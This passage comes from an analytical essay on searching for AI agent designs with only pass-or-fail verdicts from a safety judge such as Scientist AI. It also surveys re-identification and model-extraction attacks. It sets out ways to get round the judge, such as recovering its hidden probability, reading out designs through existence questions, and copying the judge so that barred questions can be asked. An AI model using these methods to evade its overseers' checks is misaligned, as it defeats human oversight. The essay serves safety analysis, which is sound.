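To guarantee success, Jamieson and colleagues assume that the quantity to minimise, here the risk f, forms a single smooth bowl when plotted against the settings. More exactly, f must be strongly convex, which means that for some positive number τ and any two points x and y,

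$$f\!\left(\frac{x+y}{2}\right) \;\le\; \frac{f(x)+f(y)}{2} \;-\; \frac{\tau}{8}\,\lVert x-y \rVert^2$$

Halfway between any two points, the risk must be lower than the average of the risks at the two ends, by at least an amount that grows with the square of the distance between them. This rules out flat stretches, where a comparison would be useless. The slope must also never change too abruptly. A bowl like this has only one lowest point, so the search can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest.

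The speed of the search depends on when the answers are wrong. If every comparison has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the search needs roughly n log²(1/ε) comparisons, where n is the number of settings and ε is how far the result may fall short of the best. If errors are more likely when two options are close in quality, as they are for people, the search is slower. In a typical case, halving the shortfall then takes four times as many comparisons. But Jamieson and colleagues proved that a proposer who received noisy numerical scores would improve at the same rate, so yes-or-no answers are nearly as useful as scores for this kind of search.

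They handle wrong answers by repeating a question until one answer has a clear majority. That wouldn't work on Scientist AI, because it gives the same result every time it gets the same query, so repeating a mistaken comparison would only repeat the mistake.

The number of answers needed also rises with the number of settings. Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2022), in *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator*, point out that in the worst case any comparison-based method needs a number of comparisons at least proportional to the number of settings. For an agent with billions of trained weights, this rules out tuning each weight by verdict. But often only a few settings matter much. Their method compares the current settings with randomly altered copies, so each answer shows whether a random change raises or lowers the quantity being minimized. From many such answers, it estimates which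 direction of change lowers that quantity fastest. The number of comparisons then depends mainly on how many settings matter, and only logarithmically on how many there are.

Some parts of a design don't lie on a scale, such as which tools the agent gets. Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, deal with choices of this kind. There are n components, and a known list F says which combinations are allowed. Each component has a fixed but unknown weight, and the weight of a combination is the sum of its parts. The questioner may ask only which of two allowed combinations weighs less. They proved that about

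$$n \,\log^2 n \,\cdot\, \log |F|$$

comparisons are enough to find the lightest combination, whatever the list looks like. Since |F| is at most 2^n, this comes to about n² apart from logarithmic factors. If the weights are risks, then 100 possible tools give up to 10^30 agents, and the formula gives about 440,000 comparisons. That is eleven nights' work for the automated proposer, leaving aside a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify.

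Few questions are needed because one answer can settle many others. If an agent with web access and a calendar is riskier than one with email and a calendar, then web access must be riskier than email. An agent with web access and a robot arm must then be riskier than one with email and a robot arm, so the algorithm doesn't have to ask about that pair. In each round, the algorithm sorts a random sample of the remaining designs by risk. It then discards every design that the sorted order shows to be no safer than the safest one in the sample. On average this removes at least half of the remaining designs, so searching 10^30 designs takes only about a hundred rounds.

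For some of these problems, each question has to depend on the answers to earlier ones. One example is finding the lowest-weight set of links to cut to split a network in two, when the weight of each link is unknown. Cohen-Addad and colleagues note that any list of comparisons drawn up in advance for this problem must be exponentially long in the worst case.

But a search that asks few questions can still require a lot of computation. The proposer has to keep track of every design it hasn't yet ruled out, and nobody can store 10^30 of them. The verdicts may contain enough information to identify the best design even if the proposer lacks the computing power to work it out.

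Cohen-Addad and colleagues show that the work stays manageable whenever there is an efficient way to certify an optimum. A certificate is a short list of allowed designs, beginning with the supposed best. If comparisons confirm that the list runs from safest to riskiest, no allowed design can be safer than the first. The algorithm starts with a guess at the risk of every component, finds the design that would be best if the guess were right, and produces a certificate for it. The judge then compares each design on the list with the next. If they are all in order, the search is over. If a pair is in the wrong order, the guess was wrong, and so is every other guess that puts that pair in the same order. The algorithm discards all of these and takes a new guess from the middle of what remains. For yes-or-no choices of components, it needs at most about n⁴ rounds.

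Being able to certify that no allowed design is safer than a given one is therefore enough to find an optimal design. But such a certificate is much stronger than a pass, which shows only that the given design is acceptable.

The other important assumption is that risks add up. Web access and long-range planning might each be fairly harmless alone but dangerous together. If so, the reasoning about email and robot arms fails. A proposer could treat each pair of tools as an extra component with its own risk. With 100 tools there are 4,950 pairs, and the formula then gives about 76 million comparisons, or more than five years of nightly runs. Accounting for dangers that arise only when many tools are combined would take far more comparisons.

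### Searching with single-design questions

A judge might refuse to compare designs or say whether a certain kind of design exists, and answer only "Does this design pass?" The proposer can still search if it has its own measure of what it wants, such as an agent's score on a set of chemistry problems. It uses the judge's answers to find the limits of what passes, and looks for the most capable design within them.

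The chemistry team has already done a little of this. Its design passed with one day of planning and failed with a month. If the team tried a period halfway between and kept halving the gap, it could find the longest passing period to within a day in about five questions.

*Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (Lee, Sidford and Vempala, 2017) shows how to do this with many settings at once. The algorithm starts from a point known to be inside the permitted region. It searches outwards in a straight line, repeatedly halving the gap between a permitted point and a forbidden one until it locates the boundary. It repeats this from slightly shifted starting points, changing one setting at a time, and uses the differences to estimate how the boundary tilts. This gives a flat surface with the whole permitted region on one side, and finding it takes about n questions, apart from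 logarithmic factors, where n is the number of settings. Each such surface lets the algorithm discard part of the space, and about n of them are enough to close in on the best point, so the whole search takes about n² questions.

Needing only about n² questions is a large improvement on earlier methods. The classic textbook method appears to need at least n^10, and later methods based on random walks reduced this to about n^4.5. For 20 settings, n² is 400 and n^10 is about ten trillion, ignoring logarithmic factors.

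The guarantee depends on several conditions. The permitted region must be convex, so that if two designs pass, every design on the straight line between them passes too. The proposer needs a passing design to start from, with some room around it, and a limit on how far away the passing designs can be. The capability score must also have a single peak, with no lesser peaks where the search could get stuck. (In the mathematics, the score turned upside down must be convex.)

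These conditions are plausible for spending limits, planning periods and other numerical settings. They make little sense for code, because there is no straight line between two programs, and changing one character can break a working program.

Existence questions also help here. If the score is a weighted sum of the settings and the judge will answer "Does any passing design score at least this much?", about n questions are enough, again ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 settings, that means roughly a thousand questions instead of a million.

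### Which questions a general Predictor would accept

A proposer can therefore search a regular design space with modest questions, or an irregular one if the judge answers existence questions. *Information Complexity of Mixed-integer Convex Optimization* (Basu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the choice of questions can matter in problems that combine numerical settings with whole-number choices. A questioner who may ask any yes-or-no question can ask for the binary digits of the best solution, and the number of questions then grows only in proportion to the number of settings and choices. If each question may concern only what happens at a single point, the number needed at least doubles with every extra whole-number choice, so thirty such choices multiply it by at least a billion.

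This doubling remains even if each answer gives the full value and slope at the point instead of one bit. A single bit about all the designs can be more useful than a long answer about one of them, so limiting answers to pass or fail doesn't make up for letting people ask about anything.

Scientist AI would accept questions about all designs at once unless its operators barred them, because a statement such as "Some passing design begins with 101" is either true or false. The query language Bengio and colleagues define also allows "not" and "and", so a proposer can add requirements, such as the ability to run a laboratory.

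The Predictor also takes context into account, which makes the readout even simpler. A proposer could supply the statement "The first passing design in numerical order begins with 101" as context, ask how likely the next bit is to be 0, add the likelier bit to the end, and repeat. Chatbots write text in much the same way, by predicting the next piece from everything before it.

The Predictor's answers can guide a search even if it can't answer confidently about most groups of designs. If it gives a 48% chance that some passing design begins with 1010 and a 61% chance for 1011, a proposer that can recover those figures will try 1011 first. The limit on query length is a more serious obstacle, because each question in a readout contains all the bits found so far. For a large design, the questions would exceed the limit before the readout finished, unless the proposer found a shorter way to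 describe the part it already had.

Barring existence questions by their wording would be hard. "The first passing design in numerical order begins with 0" and "The number of passing designs below this one is zero" don't contain the word "any", but both reveal the same thing as an existence question. The operators would be safer writing the statement themselves, with one blank for the proposer to fill with a complete design. This would block existence questions, comparisons and direct changes to the threshold, but not the trick with the random number.

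It would also let the proposer ask unlimited single-design questions. The proposer could use the answers to tune numerical settings, or collect enough verdicts to train a copy of the judge and then ask the copy the barred questions. Finding new code this way would be much harder, and people on AI safety forums disagree about whether being able to recognise a good plan is enough to find one.

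## The case that checking a design is not the same as finding one

A judge that can only answer questions about one design at a time can still serve as a filter. The proposer writes candidates, submits them one by one and keeps the first that passes. Sceptics of the search argument think that this is often the best a proposer could do with such a judge, and that it is a very inefficient way to design anything.

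### The price of filtering

If a fraction p of the candidates pass and each candidate is drawn independently, finding the first one that passes takes 1/p questions on average and narrows the field by log₂(1/p) bits. The table applies this to the automated proposer that asks forty thousand questions a night.

| Share of candidates that pass | Bits gained by the first pass | Average number of questions | Time needed |
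|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 15 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 1 million | 25 nights |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | 1 billion | 68 years |
| 1 in a trillion | 40 | 1 trillion | 68,000 years |

Filtering takes twice as many questions for each extra bit, whereas a readout with existence questions takes only one more. A million questions therefore yield about 20 bits by filtering and up to a million by readout.

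The verdicts carry so little information here because almost all of them are expected failures. A verdict carries a full bit only when pass and fail are equally likely. If one candidate in a million passes, a million verdicts together carry only about 21 bits on average.

A proposer also has to allow for needing more tries than average. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, does the same arithmetic for testers who try random inputs on an AI model until one triggers hidden misbehaviour. If one input in 1,000 does so, the testers need 1,000 tries on average, but 2,996 for a 95% chance of finding one and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

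The fraction p depends on the proposer as well as on the design space. Random bits hardly ever make a program that runs, but two of the chemistry team's first four designs passed. The four verdicts supplied at most four bits of a design that fills a large file. The rest came from the team's knowledge and from software other people had written, so the sceptics think the team did the designing and the judge contributed very little.

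An agent that does nothing can also pass easily, so the candidates have to be capable as well as safe. The proposer can often test capability without the judge and submit only the designs that do well. The judge then has fewer questions to answer, but somebody still has to write and test all the candidates that are never submitted.

### When a failure gives no hint

Filtering wastes whatever the proposer could learn from a failed design, which is sometimes a lot. A lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief can open it in at most 60 tries. Without the clicks, a combination with five correct digits fails in the same way as one with none, and the thief can use earlier tries only to avoid repeats.

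Computer scientists deliberately build functions that give no sign of whether a guess is close. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, and changing one letter of the file scrambles the whole string. The string is quick to compute, but for a good hash function nobody knows how to recover the file from it much better than by guessing. Suppose somebody picks a secret 100-bit design and publishes only its hash, and the judge passes a design only if its hash matches. Each check takes a microsecond, but the proposer might need 10^30 of them, and it would learn nothing from a billion failures about where to look next.

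Srivastava proves that adaptive questioning can be useless in this way. The proof concerns a tester who has m questions to find an input on which a model misbehaves. A random rule h gives every input x a number, and the model misbehaves only where that number, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is below ε. The rule is a polynomial with m random coefficients:

$$h(x) = a_{m-1}x^{m-1} + \dots + a_1 x + a_0 \pmod q$$

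For m = 2 and q = 7, this is h(x) = a₁x + a₀, with remainders after division by 7. If the tester somehow learned that h(1) = 3, then h(2) could still be anything from 0 to 6 with equal probability, because each value goes with a different a₁. Only a third question would have a predictable answer, and the tester has only two. With m coefficients the same holds for all m questions. Each one has a chance ε of hitting the misbehaviour, whatever the earlier answers were, so

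$$P(\text{at least one hit in } m \text{ questions}) \;\le\; m\varepsilon$$

Twenty questions raise the chance of a hit at most twentyfold, while the counting bound would allow a rise of about a millionfold.

This step holds whatever x stands for, so it also covers a proposer looking for designs that pass. But it is a worst case, and Srivastava leaves open whether adaptive questioning helps with less contrived models. The theorem proves that there can be a design space where checking one design gives no hint about the others. Real agent designs don't look much like that, at least in their numerical settings, since an agent that plans 29 days ahead is probably about as risky as one that plans 30.

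Srivastava also gives a cryptographic example, in which each input is a pair (x, π) and the model misbehaves when f(π) = x. The function f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A tester who can't compute f has almost no chance of finding such a pair, but one who can compute it can make a pair in a single step by choosing π and calculating x. So something that is nearly impossible to find by checking may be easy to make for a person who knows how it works. Similarly, when engineers build a system around a safety proof, the design knowledge comes from the proof, and the judge only confirms it.

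### An argument on LessWrong

In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022), two researchers argued about how common such cases are. The post retells a conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth about asking an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. An optimistic researcher might expect to request 100 plans, find about half of them reasonable, and throw out the rest. Wentworth replied that the space of plans is exponentially large and most plans don't work. He said most of those that do work involve gathering power in ways that are bad for people, because power is useful for nearly everything and human values take many bits to specify. Even a researcher who could recognise every bad plan would have to read an enormous number before reaching a good one.

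The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt didn't see why it mattered whether 1% of plans were good or 0.00000001% (*All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*). He argued that anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can attach an optimiser to the test, and that the difference in rarity is only 7 bits versus 33. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, asked how that would work if testing a plan took ten hours of thinking about its consequences.

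Steinhardt proposed the method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watch pairs of short clips of an AI's behaviour and choose the better one. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and the AI trains on the network's predictions, so people don't have to judge everything it does. In Atari games and simulated robot movement, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the AI's interactions.

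Habryka answered that the network would have nothing to learn from. To get even one approved plan, he would expect to sample 10^8 plans, and at ten hours each that takes about 100,000 years. (He seems to have missed the percent sign. Steinhardt's figure is one plan in ten billion, which would take about 11 million years.)

He also doubted that rare successes can always be turned into reliable ones. A Go program might beat a much stronger program once in 100,000 games. Winning half the games would take only about 16 more bits, but the weak program loses for a reason, and its lucky wins may contain no method that anyone could extract. Similarly, an AI that usually proposes dangerous plans might stumble on a safe one without having a reliable way to produce more.

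Steinhardt accepted the arithmetic for the case in which every failed plan looks the same. He thought people would rarely be in that position, because they can compare two failures and move towards the better one. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people judge which of two attempts looked more like one. The robot would have had great trouble learning if people had told it only whether each attempt succeeded.

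He also suggested that people label the part of a plan that is wrong. If they point to step 37 of a 100-step plan, the planner can keep the rest, and the answer carries up to 6.6 bits instead of one. He also suggested that a very capable AI might model people and predict which plans they would approve, without ever having seen an approved plan.

To deal with a system's built-in bias towards dangerous plans, Steinhardt suggested adding a penalty. If F(x) is the cost of doing the task badly with plan x, and A(x) is the cost of the approver disliking it, the system minimises

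$$F(x) + c\,A(x)$$

and its designers raise c until it pays enough attention to approval. This works best if A is graded. If A is simply 0 for a pass and 1 for a fail, and nearly everything fails, then small changes to a plan leave A at 1 and the penalty gives no direction.

All these remedies require more than a pass-or-fail verdict on a whole plan. Habryka replied that comparisons change the problem quite a bit, but he thought that at ten hours per judgement, even a full ranking wouldn't yield 33 bits in a reasonable time. He was more hopeful about detailed feedback on how a plan goes wrong, though he doubted that people would work out how to give it.

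Steinhardt in turn called 33 bits far too optimistic. He gave even odds that the number needed was between 1,000 and 100,000, but thought it unlikely that a method could supply 100 bits and then run into a fundamental obstacle. Plain filtering can't work at that scale, because 1,000 bits would take about 10^301 questions. If every verdict supplied a full bit, the automated proposer could collect 100,000 bits in two and a half nights, but a person who spent ten hours on each verdict, without breaks, would need about 14 months for 1,000 bits and 114 years for 100,000. So even with perfect questions, Steinhardt's side needs a much faster substitute for the human judge.

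Habryka also compared Steinhardt's claim to assuming away the P versus NP problem, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, and reversing a hash function is a standard example of a problem that seems easy to check but hard to solve. Steinhardt thought the comparison was misleading because training a neural network is also intractable in the worst case, and anyone who had relied on that fact would have wrongly predicted that neural networks don't work.

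When challenged, Steinhardt narrowed his claim to the large majority of problems that come up in machine learning, where he wrote that "once you can distinguish good answers you can find good answers", apart from some engineering. Habryka replied that researchers work on the problems where this turned out to be true. People can easily tell whether a self-driving car has crashed, whether a novel is as good as Harry Potter or whether an AI has broken into a computer system, but he thought this had not made the tasks easy. He added that he was confused about which problems Steinhardt's claim holds for.

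Habryka's hacking example is less convincing now that AI models have become much better at breaking into computer systems. Their improvement is some evidence for Steinhardt's claim, but it isn't very direct, because these models learned from far more than a list of which attacks had worked. Experiments that train AI on pass-or-fail rewards are a better test of the claim.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different objection in response to *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* He pointed out that its argument about curing cancer has the same structure when applied to beating a chess grandmaster, where it clearly fails. There are astronomically many possible chess games, but programs find good moves because they can score a position long before the game ends. A huge number of possibilities is therefore not enough to make a search hard.

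Sceptics can also argue from the judge's mistakes. Suppose one design in a million is safe, and the judge wrongly passes one unsafe design in a thousand. The judge then passes about a thousand unsafe designs for every safe one, and asking the same judge more questions won't separate them. Its error rate limits it to about 10 bits of selection for safety. When a commenter made this argument about plans, Steinhardt replied that people can check twice and combine several sources of information. The commenter answered that the checks wouldn't be independent, because a plan that wrongly passes one check is more likely to pass the next. Steinhardt's remedy would be especially hard to apply to a single Scientist AI, since it gives identical answers to identical questions.

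The whole exchange is about plans, but finding a good agent design may take fewer bits than finding a good plan. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, explained in the same comments that a complete plan for a series of biology experiments would need a branch for every possible result, so nobody could write it down. An agent that looks at the actual results and decides what to do next is much shorter to specify. But each verdict on an agent design is harder to reach, because the judge has to predict what the agent would do in situations that nobody has listed.

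### The needle in a haystack

Bengio and colleagues rely on a similar idea in their safety argument. They compare a result that aimless behaviour would almost never reach to a needle in a haystack, and argue that finding it reliably takes optimisation guided by a signal of how close the search is. They withhold any such signal from the Predictor's training, so they expect training to miss the rare Predictors whose errors would combine to cause serious harm.

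Their bound on the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest fraction of Predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error. The second is the factor by which training might raise that fraction. They expect this factor to be small because nothing in the training favours dangerous Predictors.

The general idea carries over to a user's search, but the protection doesn't, because nobody stops the proposer from learning how close it is getting. Without that information it could only filter designs, as the sceptics say. But it picks each design based on how the last one did, and it can run its own capability tests, ask for comparisons, or recover the Predictor's probability by moving the threshold. The factor that Bengio and colleagues expect to stay small could then be large. For twenty verdicts, it might be anything from twentyfold,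 if the design space gives no hints, to a millionfold, the limit set by the counting bound.

The search also needs no signal to guide it if suitable designs are common enough. If one candidate in a million is suitable, the automated proposer can find it with 25 nights of blind filtering, which an AI company could easily manage.

### Existence questions and the judge's own work

Existence questions move the hard work from the proposer to the judge. They work however irregular the design space is, so the proposer could read out the secret 100-bit design with only 100 of them. But to answer them correctly, the judge would have to break the hash function.

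Scientist AI probably couldn't do that work. Bengio and colleagues define honesty to allow for mistakes, and they accept that limited computing power restricts how closely the Predictor can match the ideal answer. A Predictor that couldn't reverse the hash would do best to answer 50% each time, which would be honest but unhelpful.

Partial knowledge wouldn't help much either, because errors compound over a readout. If the Predictor got each answer right 90% of the time, the chance of 100 right answers in a row would be about one in 38,000.

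If the question is whether any design in a group passes, one passing design justifies a yes, but a no has to rule out every design in the group. For designs that begin with 0, that means ruling out 2^99 of them. Scientist AI has a component called the Explainer, which suggests statements that might bear on a question, much as a proof sketch bears on a conjecture, and the Predictor then weighs them. The most useful suggestion for this kind of question would be a design that passes. If the Explainer came up with one, Scientist AI would have done the designing, and the proposer would be reading out the result.

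Sometimes, however, a general argument covers a whole group of designs at once. For example, the judge might be able to rule out every agent with unsupervised access to a bank account, whatever the rest of its code. The proposer should therefore group designs by meaningful features, such as which tools they use or how far ahead they plan, instead of by their first few bits. Scientist AI might answer many questions about such features well, and its answers could settle the main design choices, leaving the proposer to write the code.

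### What the two sides differ on

Steinhardt and Habryka disagree mainly about how smooth the relevant spaces are, and hardly at all about mathematics. Steinhardt accepted that filtering is hopeless when all failures look alike, and Habryka accepted that machine learning often gets from recognising good answers to producing them. An agent design contains both neural networks and program code. Neural networks suit Steinhardt's view, because a small change to a weight usually makes a small change in behaviour, so even a bad network gives some indication of how to improve it. Program code suits Habryka's view better, because there is no smooth path from one working version to another.

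A good proposer can make up for a rough design space. If a skilled programmer, human or AI, raises the share of candidates that pass from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the search takes a millionth as many questions. That reduction is worth about 20 bits of information, which come from the programmer, so a sceptic can still say that the judge didn't find the design. But if the programmer couldn't have picked out the right candidate without the judge, someone worried about the finished agent may not care much which of them supplied the bits.

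Faster verdicts help filtering, but only by a limited amount. Replacing Habryka's ten-hour judgement with a judge that answers forty thousand questions in the same time adds about 15 bits to what filtering can achieve. Scientist AI could fall anywhere between these two speeds. Bengio and colleagues describe a fast mode, in which the neural network answers directly, and a slow mode, which averages over explanations from the Explainer. They warn that fast answers can be unreliable on unfamiliar material, which new agent designs are likely to be. If the slow mode took an hour per design, the automated proposer could have ten designs checked a night, and a year of filtering would give it about 12 bits.

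## What yes-or-no answers have revealed in privacy and model-copying research

How much a proposer learns from each verdict depends on how regular the judge's answers are, and nobody can measure that until such a judge exists. Researchers in privacy and computer security have measured how much can be learned from other systems that give very short answers, including genetic databases and image classifiers. The operators of some of these systems chose short answers because they expected them to be safe.

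### Genetic databases

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international body that promotes sharing genetic data, set up the Beacon Project to see whether institutions would share data in the simplest possible form. A beacon is a web service attached to a database of genomes. Users can ask whether anyone in the database has a particular genetic variant, such as the letter A at position 100,735 on chromosome 3, and the beacon answers yes or no.

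GA4GH knew that these answers would reveal something about the people in a database, but it considered the risk acceptable. *Addressing Beacon re-identification attacks* (Raisaro, Tramèr and colleagues, 2017) gives its reasons. The questions were very restricted, and each beacon covered many people. Anyone looking for a particular person would also already need much of that person's genome, and could check it directly for signs of disease.

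*Privacy Risks from Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons* (Shringarpure and Bustamante, 2015) showed that many answers combined can reveal whether a person is in the database. An attacker who has part of the person's genome asks about variants that the person carries and counts the yes answers. If the person is in the database, their own genome produces a yes almost every time, so the count is higher than it would otherwise be. For a beacon with 1,000 people, 5,000 questions are enough to tell the difference. In an existing beacon, Shringarpure and Bustamante detected a participant in the Personal Genome Project with 1,000 questions.

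The fact that someone is in a database can be sensitive. One beacon held data from families in which one child has autism. Shringarpure and Bustamante estimated that finding someone in it would take nearly 35,000 questions, according to The Transmitter's *Some genetic repositories may put private details at risk*. Finding someone would reveal that the person either has autism or has a relative who does.

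In *Beacon project mitigates privacy risks while maximizing value of responsible data sharing*, GA4GH welcomed the analysis but pointed out that the attack works only if the questioner already has the genome of that person or a very close relative, a situation it called exceptional.

Raisaro and colleagues then found a much faster attack, which starts with the rarest variants. Suppose a variant appears on one in 2,000 copies of a chromosome. Everyone has two copies, so a beacon with 251 people covers 502 of them. If the target is not in the beacon, the chance of a yes is

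$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{502} \approx 0.22$$

If the target is in the beacon, the answer is yes unless there was a sequencing error, so a single no practically rules the person out. For someone who isn't in the beacon, three variants this rare would all get a yes only about 1% of the time.

In a test on a beacon with 251 people of European ancestry, an attacker who knew how common each variant was among Europeans needed three questions per person to identify every member tested, while wrongly flagging 5% of outsiders. An attacker who had only East Asian figures needed 36 questions.

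The number of questions needed had fallen from thousands to three in about two years, although the two results come from beacons of different sizes. A cap of 500 questions, which might have seemed cautious in 2015, would have been useless by 2017. Raisaro and colleagues proposed a budget that depends on how much each answer reveals. *The Portuguese Beacon* still describes the lack of query limits as a risk, even when the answers are only yes or no.

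All these attacks confirm something about a genome that the attacker already has. Saleem, Cicek and Sav (2025), in *Beacon Reconstruction Attack*, tried to recover genomes the attacker had never seen. They simulated a beacon with 50 people and asked it one question about each of 1,000 variants. A yes shows that somebody carries the variant, but not who, so their method first assigns each variant to random people, based on how common it is in the population. It then adjusts the assignments until variants that people tend to inherit together mostly end up in the same person.

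Saleem and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which is 100% if the method assigns every variant to all the right people and nobody else. The method scored 53.4%, compared with 37% for the random assignment it started from. The score fell to 32% when they used population figures from people of Mexican ancestry, which didn't match the beacon. It was 67% if the beacon also reported how common each variant was among its members.

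A table of 50 people and 1,000 variants has 50,000 entries, but the 1,000 yes-or-no answers carried at most 1,000 bits, so most of what the method got right came from public statistics about human genes. The random assignment also used the answers, so the 37% doesn't measure what the attacker could do without the beacon.

Saleem and colleagues then used reconstructed genomes to look for the same people in a second beacon. They found 41 out of 50 people, using at most 21 questions for each. This weakens GA4GH's reply, because the attacker no longer needs to start with the person's genome. But these reconstructions came from a beacon that reported frequencies, so yes-or-no answers alone might not have been enough.

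### Membership in a model's training data

AI models can similarly reveal whose data they were trained on. In a membership inference attack, someone with a particular record, such as a patient's scan, tries to work out whether a model was trained on it. Models tend to give higher confidence scores to examples from their training data, so early attacks relied on those scores. An obvious defence is to hide the scores and return only the label, such as "healthy" or "ill". A judge that turns a probability into pass or fail relies on the same defence.

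Hiding the score turned out to be a weak defence. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) made slight changes to a record and checked whether the label stayed the same. A label that stays the same under larger changes indicates higher confidence, so the labels reveal roughly what the hidden score would have shown. A proposer can estimate a judge's hidden probability in much the same way, by altering a design until the verdict changes.

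On data other than images, label-only attacks that asked 10,000 questions came within four percentage points of attacks that saw the model's confidence scores. On images, the strongest single label-only attack did at least as well as those that saw scores, and a combination of two label-only attacks did better than any other attack. All the attacks became weaker as the training set grew, because the model treated training examples and new ones more alike.

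According to *OSLO* (2024), earlier label-only attacks typically need many questions and struggle to identify people in the data without also flagging people who aren't. The paper proposes an attack that needs only one question. As with the early beacon attacks, the attacker learns a single fact about a record they already have, which is much less than they would need to design something new.

### Copying a simple rule

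Model extraction is closer to design search, because the questioner ends up with a working copy of the system that gave the answers. An early study, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005), presented efficient methods for learning about linear classifiers through questions and tested them on real spam data. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an item by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The questioner in this study needs only enough information to find a good item that passes, not a perfect copy of the classifier, and a proposer wants much the same from a judge.

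Researchers later aimed for exact copies. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) dates the first exact copies of logistic regression models, which are linear classifiers that also give probabilities, to 2016. Florian Tramèr and colleagues published their work on copying models through online prediction services that same year.

A simple example shows why a linear rule is so easy to copy. Suppose a judge looks at 100 numerical features of an agent design, such as its planning period and its spending limit, and passes the design if

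$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_{100}\, x_{100} \;\le\; 1$$

Here the x's are the features and the w's are secret positive weights. The proposer starts with a design in which every feature is zero, which passes, and raises only the planning period. If the design starts to fail at 50 days, each day uses 1/50 of the allowance. If the design starts to fail at $2,000 a month when only spending is raised, each dollar uses 1/2,000. The proposer can now predict that an agent that plans 25 days ahead and spends $1,000 a month is exactly at the limit, although it has never submitted a design that combines the two.

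Repeated halving locates each limit to within a fraction ε of its range in log₂(1/ε) questions, so copying the whole rule takes about

$$100 \times \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

That is about 660 questions for an error of 1%, about 1,000 for 0.1%, and about 2,000 for one in a million. If all 100 errors pointed the same way, they could add up to a much larger error, and guarding against this takes about seven more questions per feature. No method can do much better, since just writing down 100 weights to precision ε takes about 100 × log₂(1/ε) bits.

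If each feature could take only ten values, there would be 10^100 possible designs. About a thousand verdicts would let the proposer predict nearly all the rest, because the number of verdicts needed depends on how complicated the rule is and hardly at all on how many designs there are. The method uses only questions about one design at a time, so refusing to answer comparison and existence questions wouldn't prevent it.

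In practice, some answers may be wrong. In *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting*, Chen, Hassani and Karbasi study how to learn a linear rule despite such errors when the learner can make up its own questions.

### Copying neural networks from their labels

A neural network is much harder to copy than a linear rule. The networks in this research consist of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Someone who sees only the final label, such as "dog" or "car", can't observe this directly. But the boundary between "dog" pictures and "car" pictures consists of flat pieces that meet at bends where a neuron switches on or off, and the positions of enough bends determine the weights.

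In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) recovered all 935,370 parameters of a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. The best earlier method had worked only on networks with up to four neurons and would have needed about 2^256 steps for this one. The main calculations took about a day on a 256-core computer.

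But this was a proof of concept that an outsider could not have carried out in the same way. Carlini and colleagues calculated some quantities from the network itself instead of finding them through questions. When they worked on one layer, they assumed they had already copied the earlier layers perfectly. They also left out the time needed to match each bend to its neuron, which would have taken weeks with a simple method.

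Deeper networks are also harder to copy. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, trained networks with 20 layers and found that some neurons in the deeper layers almost never switched. A neuron that never switches causes no bends. For the most extreme neurons, the number of questions needed to see a switch grew exponentially with depth. Leaving even one almost-always-on neuron out of the copy causes errors that carry over into later layers and can ruin the rest of the attack.

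Ito and colleagues got around part of this problem by inferring the missing weights from the behaviour of the next layer. The copy gives the same answers as the original if those neurons stay in their usual state.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the same researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo, later copied ordinary trained networks from start to finish without any inside access. They believe nobody had done this before, though an update to Carlini and colleagues' paper had reported doing it for an artificial network with specially chosen weights. The networks Ito, Miura and Todo used had 16 neurons per hidden layer and were trained on pictures of handwritten digits or of clothing.

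| Hidden layers | Parameters | Questions | Agreement with the original (digits) | Agreement with the original (clothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.9% | 99.7% |

These networks are tiny, but copying them takes an enormous number of questions. Adding two layers increased the number of parameters by only 4% but multiplied the number of questions needed by about 20. At forty thousand questions a night, copying the smaller networks would take about 360 years, and copying the larger ones would take more than 7,000.

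The attack on the smaller network needed about 40,000 times as many answers as the minimum implied by counting bits. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the network contains about 430,000 bits. An answer with ten possible labels carries up to 3.3 bits, so 130,000 answers could be enough in principle. Most of the attack's questions went into finding the bends, and each of those questions revealed very little about the weights.

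Other recent work has made copying more practical, though the attacker still has to ask the questions. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) cut the computing time by several orders of magnitude with a faster way to match bends to neurons, and tested the method on networks up to LeNet-5, a small image classifier. Most attacks assume that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how they are arranged. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can work this out for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. They recovered the arrangement correctly for every network they tested, with only a few extra questions.

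### What a copy of the judge would allow

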